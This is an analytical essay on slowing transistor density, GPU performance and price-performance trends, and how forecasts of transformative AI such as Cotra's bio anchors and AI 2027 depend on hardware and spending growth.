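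Intel's cost per area rose by about 7% a year from 2002 to 2012 and by 14% a year from 2012 to 2014. If TSMC's cost per area has risen at even the slower rate, the average transistor on a mixed chip has become slightly more expensive since 2020. Logic transistors would still have become about 5% cheaper each year at the slower rate, but not at the faster one. Hutcheson is therefore probably right about whole chips, but less clearly right about logic.

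Customers may still have good reason to pay for a new node, because its transistors use less power. Hutcheson thinks manufacturers now shrink transistors to make chips more valuable rather than cheaper. He notes that high-performance computing, mostly for AI and data centres, brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. But if the cost per transistor no longer falls, a chip with twice as many transistors costs about twice as much to make. The number of transistors per chip can then keep doubling only as long as buyers will pay more for each chip.

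## How fast computing performance has grown

Until the early 2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster, so chip performance grew even more quickly than transistor density. Ordinary processors then began to improve more slowly, although density was still rising on schedule. Later, AI chips improved quickly even as density growth was slowing.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power that a transistor uses to switch is

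P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose a new node cuts every length and the voltage by 30%. Capacitance also falls by 30%, and signals take 30% less time, so the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it was. Its area falls by the same factor, so the power used per square millimetre doesn't change. This rule is called Dennard scaling. It gave chipmakers twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without a hotter chip.

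The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors that switch on at very low voltages leak current when they are off. Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. With a fixed voltage, power per area rises at every node:

| One new node | Power per transistor | Power per area |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls 30%, switching speeds up 1.4-fold | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Voltage fixed, switching speeds up 1.4-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
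| Voltage and switching speed fixed | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Even at a fixed speed, a chip that can't run any hotter could use only about 70% of its transistors at once after one such node, and about half after two. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon". Flamm cites a projection that half of a chip's processing cores would be dark by 2018.

### Processors slowed down before density did

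Flamm used the SPEC test programs to measure the slowdown in Intel's desktop processors. The integer tests include tasks such as video compression, and the floating-point tests include physics and weather calculations.

| Period | Yearly gain, integer | Doubling time | Yearly gain, floating-point | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years | 64% | 1.4 years |
| 2000–2004 | 33–34% | 2.4 years | 33–34% | 2.4 years |
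| 2005–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years | 25% | 3.1 years |

Intel was still introducing new nodes on schedule around 2000, so delays can't explain a slowdown that began then. The stall in clock speeds in 2003 and 2004 explains much of the second drop but not the first. The periods also roughly match new versions of the SPEC tests, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones, so changes in the tests may account for part of the difference. They are unlikely to account for most of it, since the stall in clock speeds doesn't depend on which test is used.

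These scores barely reflect the extra cores that Intel added after 2004, which makes them a harsh measure of later chips. But a program benefits from extra cores only if programmers can divide its work among them. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, 8 cores make it 4.7 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. A server that runs many separate jobs therefore gained much more after 2004 than the table suggests, while a program that is hard to divide gained little from the extra cores.

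### Koomey's law

Growth in energy efficiency slowed too. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled roughly every year and a half for more than six decades. The doubling time is usually given as 1.57 years, and the pattern became known as Koomey's law.

In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD reported in Electronic Design that efficiency at full speed had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000, a 14-fold gain per decade compared with 83-fold at the old rate. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not examined the years after 2000 in detail in the original study, and that the slowdown appeared when he went back to the same data. New figures from AMD for 2008 to 2016 then fell almost exactly on the slower line, which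 is good evidence of the slowdown because he had found the line without them.

Supercomputers show a similar pace. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the best energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. Their data cover 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500 ranking, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. If the same machines set both trends, power use doubled about every ten years.

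Koomey and Naffziger found one measure that was still improving at nearly the old rate. The efficiency of AMD's laptop chips in typical use doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Most computers run at full speed only 1–2% of the time, so engineers could save a lot of energy by switching off idle parts. But this kind of gain has a limit. If a laptop wastes 90% of its energy while idle, eliminating the waste makes it ten times as efficient, and any further gains must come from more efficient computing. Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to approach this limit during the 2020s.

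### Nvidia's faster curve

Most of an AI model's computing time goes to multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. This work is easy to divide, so Amdahl's law barely limits it, and GPUs can spread it across thousands of small cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They measured performance separately for numbers stored in 16, 32 and 64 bits; numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take less work to process.

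| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Yearly growth, best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% |
| 32-bit performance | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% |
| 64-bit performance | 20–40% | 3.79–2.05 years | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |

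The range for 64-bit performance reflects the difference between GPUs with many 64-bit units and those with few. Nvidia has recently given these units less space on its chips. The H100 of 2022 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the B300 of 2025 can do fewer than 2 trillion. So part of the progress at 16 bits came from sacrificing 64-bit performance, which scientists who need precise numbers rely on.

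Faster GPUs also cost more and used more power. Among the best GPUs, 16-bit performance doubled every 1.3 years, but performance per dollar doubled only about every 2.2 years because prices rose. The price data are weak, since Nvidia rarely publishes official prices and Del Sozzo and colleagues found none for a third of the GPUs. Power use is better documented, and rose from 171 watts for the best GPU in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the best in 2025.

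All the performance figures are theoretical peaks. A GPU can reach its peak only if its memory supplies data fast enough, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, has grown much more slowly than peak performance. Bandwidth more than doubled in 2016, when Nvidia adopted stacked memory chips, but programs limited by bandwidth have still sped up far less than the 16-bit trend implies. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out that peak figures also miss improvements in software. Nvidia's programmers made the A100, a 2020 GPU, up to 2.5 times as fast on standard AI tests without changing the chip.

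### A jump in the middle

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted one exponential to each measure. This assumes a constant growth rate, so their doubling times can't show whether growth sped up. A few individual chips give a better idea of the curve's shape. The table uses 16-bit performance, or 32-bit performance for chips that had no 16-bit hardware:

| Period | Chips compared | Trillion operations per second | Growth | Doubling time |
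|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | C870 to M40 | 0.35 to 6.8 | 20-fold | 1.9 years |
| 2015–2017 | M40 to V100 | 6.8 to 125 | 18-fold | 0.5 years |
| 2017–2025 | V100 to B300 | 125 to 2,250 | 18-fold | 1.9 years |

Performance grew at almost the same rate before and after a large jump in 2016 and 2017. In 2016 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single step. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. The doubling time over the whole period was 1.4 years, which matches the fitted trend, but it would have been longer without the jump.

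Even the steady growth after 2017 depended on larger products. At 16 bits, the B200 of 2024 is as fast as the B300 and 18 times as fast as the V100. It also has about ten times as many transistors as the V100, partly because it has two dies. Most of the gain therefore came from more transistors, and performance per transistor rose only about 1.8-fold.

The 32-bit trend has a similar jump in 2020, when tensor cores began to handle a format called TF32. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as 32-bit, but its numbers have only 19 bits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the B300's generation performs 80 trillion operations per second, according to hardware data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. That is 230 times the speed of the C870, a doubling every 2.3 years.

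Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same 2.3-year doubling time for 47 AI chips when it kept the number format fixed. It counted the switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores as a separate, roughly tenfold gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for space on the same chip, so they should be analyzed together. That approach is reasonable for measuring what AI developers gained, but keeping the jump separate is safer for forecasting, because extending a single trend line would mean assuming that similar jumps will keep coming.

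### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's chief scientist has estimated how much each kind of improvement contributed. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2022 on inference, which means running an AI model that developers have already trained. The best speed rose about 1,000-fold, and he divided the gain into four factors:

| Source | Multiplied performance by | Share of the growth rate |
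|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 40% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% |

Dally probably gives manufacturing too little credit. Transistor density rose about 7.6-fold between Nvidia's K40, also a 28 nm chip, and the H100. Designers used many of the extra transistors to build tensor cores, so his split seems to attribute much of the benefit of those transistors to instructions. Without smaller transistors, chips would have had much less room for new hardware.

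The other three sources have limits that are easy to calculate. Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction the chip has to fetch and decode. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5. A tensor instruction for 8-bit numbers does 160 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead. The overhead has therefore fallen from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to less than a fifth of it. Eliminating the rest would save only about 16% of the total, so most of this gain has already happened.

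Shorter numbers help because multipliers shrink quickly as the numbers get shorter. In one older process, a multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up 7,700 square micrometres, and one for 8-bit integers takes up 282. But going from 32 bits to 8 took two halvings, and the 4-bit formats Nvidia added in 2024 took a third. Two more would reduce each number to a single bit, and AI models may become inaccurate well before that.

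Skipping zeros, known as sparsity, requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. It doubles peak speed, but only for models that developers can adapt to this pattern. Requiring three zeros out of four could double the speed again, but with a greater risk of errors.

These gains also explain "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 Nvidia advertised a thousandfold improvement in eight years, a doubling about every ten months. It compared 16-bit performance in 2016 with 4-bit performance in 2024 and counted sparsity only for the later chip. Shorter numbers and sparsity account for a factor of about 8. The remaining factor of about 130 includes the gain from adding tensor cores.

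In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports that Dally expects rapid gains to continue through simpler numbers, more sparsity and better memory circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt the past rates will last, because many of the improvements were short-term solutions. Their doubts seem better founded, although Dally's team has found large gains before and could find a new source of them.

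### What a dollar buys

Faster chips are less impressive if they cost proportionally more. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It used sales and prices for 24 chips, adjusted for inflation:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same performance at both.

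By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch's earlier estimates were slower:

| Data | Performance measured | Yearly growth per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Best GPUs in that set | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
| GPUs used for AI in that set | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
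| Chips sold, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for number of bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

Another of its estimates, from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), is a doubling every 2.6 years, which falls within this range.

The rise from 33% to 49% in the table doesn't show that growth is speeding up, because the two analyses used different methods. The older one, also by Epoch AI, gave every GPU model equal weight and measured ordinary 32-bit performance, which leaves out tensor cores. The new one weights chips by spending and includes tensor cores. A comparison over a longer period also gives no sign of a speed-up. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

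The 49% also depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. From the first quarter to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because nearly all the growth came late. The interval is probably too narrow, since it comes from resampling twelve quarters in which customers often bought the same few chips.

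Adjusting for the number of bits does not remove all of the gain from using shorter numbers. Epoch puts the GB300's performance at about 200 times the P100's, but the ratio is only about 106 at 16 bits. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the 4-bit format. On the closely related B300, 4-bit operations run 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, so the chip's adjusted performance is about 1.6 times as high at 4 bits as at 8.

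Prices are another possible source of one-time gains. Epoch values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay manufacturers, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to cheaper ones, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved, but they could make that move only once.

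### Steepening or a change of measure?

Whether performance growth has sped up depends on which kind of arithmetic is measured. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's GPUs have doubled in speed about every 2.3 years, and the overall figures show no sign of acceleration. For the fastest arithmetic that AI developers can use, growth was much faster for a few years. Developers benefited in practice, because they trained and ran models using numbers with fewer bits, and their work went faster.

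But the jump did not lastingly speed up growth. After 2017, 16-bit performance returned to its earlier doubling time of about 1.9 years. The jump left performance roughly nine times higher than two years of growth at that pace would have. To keep the long-run doubling time at 1.4 years over the next 18 years, engineers would need another ninefold jump on top of growth at the old pace. The curve would steepen only if such jumps became larger or more frequent, and two of the changes behind the last thousandfold gain, shorter numbers and more complex instructions, can add much less from now on.

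## What forecasts of AI assume about hardware growth

Many forecasters of AI first estimate how much computation an advanced system would need, and then ask when a developer could afford it. The growth of hardware enters through an identity:

available computation = spending × price-performance

This gives operations per second. The total that goes into training a model also depends on how long the computers run.

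Suppose a system needs a thousand times as much computation as a fixed budget buys today. That is almost exactly ten doublings of price-performance, and the wait depends on the shape of the curve:

| Path of price-performance | Wait for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 20 years |
| Doubles every three years | 30 years |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 times today's level | 22 years |
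| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,100 times today's level | 27 years |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 500 times today's level | Never |

On all three S-curves, price-performance starts out doubling every two years. On the one with the lowest ceiling, it is only 6% lower after ten years than under steady doubling, so a forecaster would have little warning. With that ceiling, the developer could reach the target only by more than doubling the budget. A ceiling at twice the target adds just two years to the wait.

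### Forecasts based on the human brain

The earliest forecasters to rely on hardware growth estimated when computers would match the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI for the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which lists these predictions, says the method has a surprisingly good track record.

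Even if Kurzweil's date proves right, that would not confirm his double-exponential forecast of hardware growth, which was about a hundred times too high by 2023. AI companies made up for the shortfall by spending far more than he assumed.

Around 2008 a web tool called The Uncertain Future let people build their own forecasts. It asked when Moore's law would level off if nothing disruptive happened first, and users could load ready-made distributions based on three people's statements:

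| Person | Statement | What the tool took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive | The trend will continue through 2029 | Regular doubling until 2029 |
| Gordon Moore | A fundamental limit is 10 to 20 years away (said in 2005) | Growth levels off around 2015 or 2025 |
| Ray Kurzweil | New kinds of computing will replace old ones | Exponential growth for at least a century |

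The tool also included a quotation of Tuomi's argument that demand for faster chips would disappear, but had no distribution for it. The question did not allow for the growth rate to increase, and even Kurzweil was described as believing in a steady exponential.

The tool also did not allow for growth that slowed without stopping, and that turned out to matter more. It assumed that computing per dollar would double every 18 months. A user who correctly guessed that growth would not level off by 2025 would have expected a 2,600-fold gain over 17 years. At the doubling time of 2.5 years that Epoch AI later measured for GPUs, the gain would have been about 110-fold.

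Growth in computing per dollar was slowing at about the time the tool appeared. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, found in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that computing per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years. Over the last six to eight years, however, it had grown at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3 to 5 years. The group warned that predictions of AI could go wrong if computing prices departed from their long-run trend.

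### Cotra's ceiling

The most influential forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train it from six comparisons with biology. One uses the total computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32.

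According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra then made three assumptions about what developers could afford:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

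Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

The ceiling on hardware has almost no effect on that date. The ceiling is a millionfold gain in price-performance, which would take 50 years at one doubling every 2.5 years. By 2050 price-performance would have risen about 4,000-fold, or 0.4% of the ceiling, so growth would hardly have begun to slow.

The slope matters more. If price-performance doubled every 3.5 years instead, computation in 2052 would cost about 13 times as much as she assumed. Under her other assumptions, this would delay the median by roughly five years, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

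Cotra called hardware prices one of the less informed parts of her model, but she did sketch where the next 20 years of gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the factors:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs specialised for AI | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 |
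| Economies of scale and further optimisation | 2 |
| All five | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. Better transistors supply only 22% of the growth, so the forecast depends much less on density than its critics assumed. A slowdown would even produce some of the gains, because a chip that stays competitive for longer can earn back its cost over more years. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes this as hardware getting better first and cheaper later. AI chips have not yet reached the cheaper phase, since Nvidia's prices have been rising.

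Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on both spending and price-performance. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Effective computation, which is real computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that algorithms turned out to matter more. That is right about the first six years, but it doesn't show that a price curve running to 2100 is correct. Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra gave the halving time a single fixed value, even though it is uncertain and may change. His criticism still holds, because a fixed value makes the range of possible dates look too narrow.

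### A plateau from the size of atoms

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to derive a ceiling on GPU performance instead of choosing one. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress in ordinary 32-bit performance.

Their forecast has three stages:

1. Transistors shrink at the historical rate until they reach a physical limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought this limit probably lay between 0.7 and 3 nanometres.
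2. Transistors stop shrinking, but designers keep adding cores by building each one from fewer transistors.
3. Cores reach their own minimum size, and performance stays flat.

The smallest number of transistors per core in the data was about 600,000, and for GPUs used in AI it was about 2.4 million. Across 1,000 runs of the forecast with different limits, the median date was 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and 2033 for the number of cores to stop growing. Performance in these runs levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

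Chips have followed the forecast so far. Nvidia's B300 generation of 2025 performs 8 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, just below the predicted range. Its tensor cores make it much faster at 16 bits, but the forecast leaves them out. If GPUs keep doubling in speed every 2.3 years, they will reach the top of the range in about 2033. These speeds do not yet support a plateau, because a plain exponential would have predicted them too.

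Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's dates rest on a questionable measurement, because they took the node name as the size of a transistor. They checked that the smallest dimension of a transistor had historically shrunk along with the names, but they had few GPUs with modern transistors. Imec plans a node named 0.3 nm, but its transistors will not actually be smaller than the paper's hard limit of 0.7 nm. On the other hand, they assumed that shrinking would continue at the pace of the previous 15 years, and density growth has slowed since 2020. The real curve may therefore bend earlier and more gently than theirs, and keep rising after 2033.

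Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's ceiling is also far lower than Cotra's. It allows at most about 12 times the B300's speed, whereas she allowed a millionfold gain over 2020. The two are not strictly comparable, because hers is per dollar and includes gains from specialised designs and cheaper manufacturing. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu convert their ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, but this seems to be a mistake, because that is how many operations an entire GPU would perform in three years. If the GPU cost $10,000, each dollar would buy 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations.

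### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, set out its hardware assumptions, which separate better chips from more chips:

| | Yearly growth until the end of 2027 | Yearly growth after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per area of chip | 1.35-fold | not stated |
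| Area of AI chips produced | 1.65-fold | about 1.25-fold |
| World's AI computation | 2.25-fold | about 1.7-fold if chips keep improving at 1.35-fold |

The leading company's share of this computation also grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own supply grows 3.4-fold.

Dean divided performance by chip area so that larger chips would not count as better ones. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, with a factor of 2.4 coming from more chip area and 2.5 from higher performance per unit of area. The latter is about 1.35-fold a year over three years. Dean attributed a 1.7-fold gain over Blackwell to the move to TSMC's 3 nm node. That looks high, since TSMC's figures for logic density give about 1.6, and a chip that combines logic with other circuits gains less.

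The forecast slowdown after 2027 comes from limited factory capacity, not from transistor density. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's capacity at its 5 and 3 nm nodes, according to Dean. AI chip production could therefore double every year for several years by taking capacity from phones and other products, while the factories grew by only about 15% a year. Once AI uses a large share of the wafers, AI chip production can't grow much faster than the factories do.

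Later forecasts have been more cautious about computation. The AI Futures Project's updated model of December 2025 put the median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers about five years later than before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes roughly one of those years to slower growth in computation and in the number of researchers, and most of the rest to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, so its agreement with that work is not independent evidence.

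A slowdown in computation could also slow AI progress more than the identity suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of task length. The doubling time that METR measured, seven months, would become fourteen.

This is a strong assumption. Training computation has recently grown about 5-fold a year, and better algorithms have contributed about another 3.5-fold a year. If algorithms improved independently of computation, halving the growth rate of computation would reduce the combined growth rate by only 28%. The combined rate would halve only if algorithmic progress also depended on computation, for instance because researchers need it for experiments.

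### More money or better chips

Epoch AI's sales data make it possible to split recent growth into the two parts of the identity. The amounts are in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth in computation sold | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold | 85% |
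| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold | 43% |

Spending accounted for about 65% of the growth over the two years combined. Its share fell in 2025 because of the switch to Blackwell chips, so a forecaster who looked at either year alone would misjudge how much growth depends on better hardware.

For the largest training runs, spending matters more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. That leaves a factor of 1.43 for price-performance, or 22% of the growth rate. Epoch AI has also divided the growth in a different way:

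| Source of growth in training computation | Yearly factor | Share of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth in leading AI supercomputers equally to increases in the number of chips and in performance per chip, which each grow 1.6-fold a year. This split can make hardware progress look more important than it is, because faster chips tend to cost more.

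How long would a thousandfold increase in training computation take if one part of the growth stopped?

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| Spending only | 3.5-fold | 5.5 |
| Price-performance only | 1.43-fold | 19 |

Over the next few years, a forecast of AI depends much more on budgets than on the slope of Moore's law. But budgets will reach their limits sooner than hardware growth will. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A thousand times that rate of spending would be about $40 trillion a year, more than the output of the American economy.

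Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from a peak of about 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips reach buyers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030, and names investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

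*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If so, matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Assuming that spending stops growing while price-performance keeps improving at the same rate gives about the same estimate.

It may even overestimate hardware growth. Sales of chips pay for research on the next ones, so if spending levels off, research probably will too. The equation of Bloom and colleagues implies that the doubling time for transistors would then keep lengthening. The two parts of the identity are therefore not independent, although forecasters usually extrapolate them separately.

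### AI that designs chips

Hardware growth could also accelerate. The research organisation Forethought has argued that AI could speed up chip design, and that the better chips would then run more AI, which would design still better chips. Tom Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model*, a successor to Cotra's forecast, includes the automation of both hardware and software research.

By Bloom and colleagues' equation, if AI raised research effort tenfold and held it there, one year would bring as much progress as ten years at today's effort, or about a 14-fold gain in transistors per chip. If effort kept growing, progress would speed up further.

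Most recent forecasters expect much less than this in the near term. Dean assumed that AI companies would use automated researchers mainly for other work. In his forecast, automated chip design raises the average chip of 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's performance per area, a gain of 9%. The AI Futures Project's newer model leaves out hardware research. One of the project's forecasters partly compensates by hand, raising from 43% to 60% the chance that AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within three years. He gives the automation of hardware research and production as one of his main reasons.

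*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (Am I Stronger Yet?) gives good reasons to doubt a runaway loop. Chip designers have long used software that runs better on better chips, yet progress has not exploded. Feedback has to be strong to sustain itself. Suppose, as in the article's example, that a company making $10 million worth of widgets a year spends $5 million to become 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs over 16 years to recover the cost. The comparison with design software is less convincing for an AI that could replace engineers as well as their tools, because engineers still do the work that the software doesn't.

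Factories are a more serious obstacle. AI might improve the layout of chips fairly quickly, because a better design can go into production on an existing node. But denser transistors need new machines and materials, which engineers have to test on real wafers. Intel's 10 nm node shows how long that can take when many techniques have to work at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors. More designs would not have relieved that shortage. Even with enough chips, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

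Physical limits would also remain. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite an estimate by the writer Veedrac that transistor density can probably still rise 20- to 100-fold, with the higher figure depending on stacking. That would take 26 to 40 years at TSMC's recent pace of one doubling every six years, but less than two years at 14-fold a year. If AI made density grow much faster, the curve would also flatten sooner, unless engineers found a way to compute without today's transistors.
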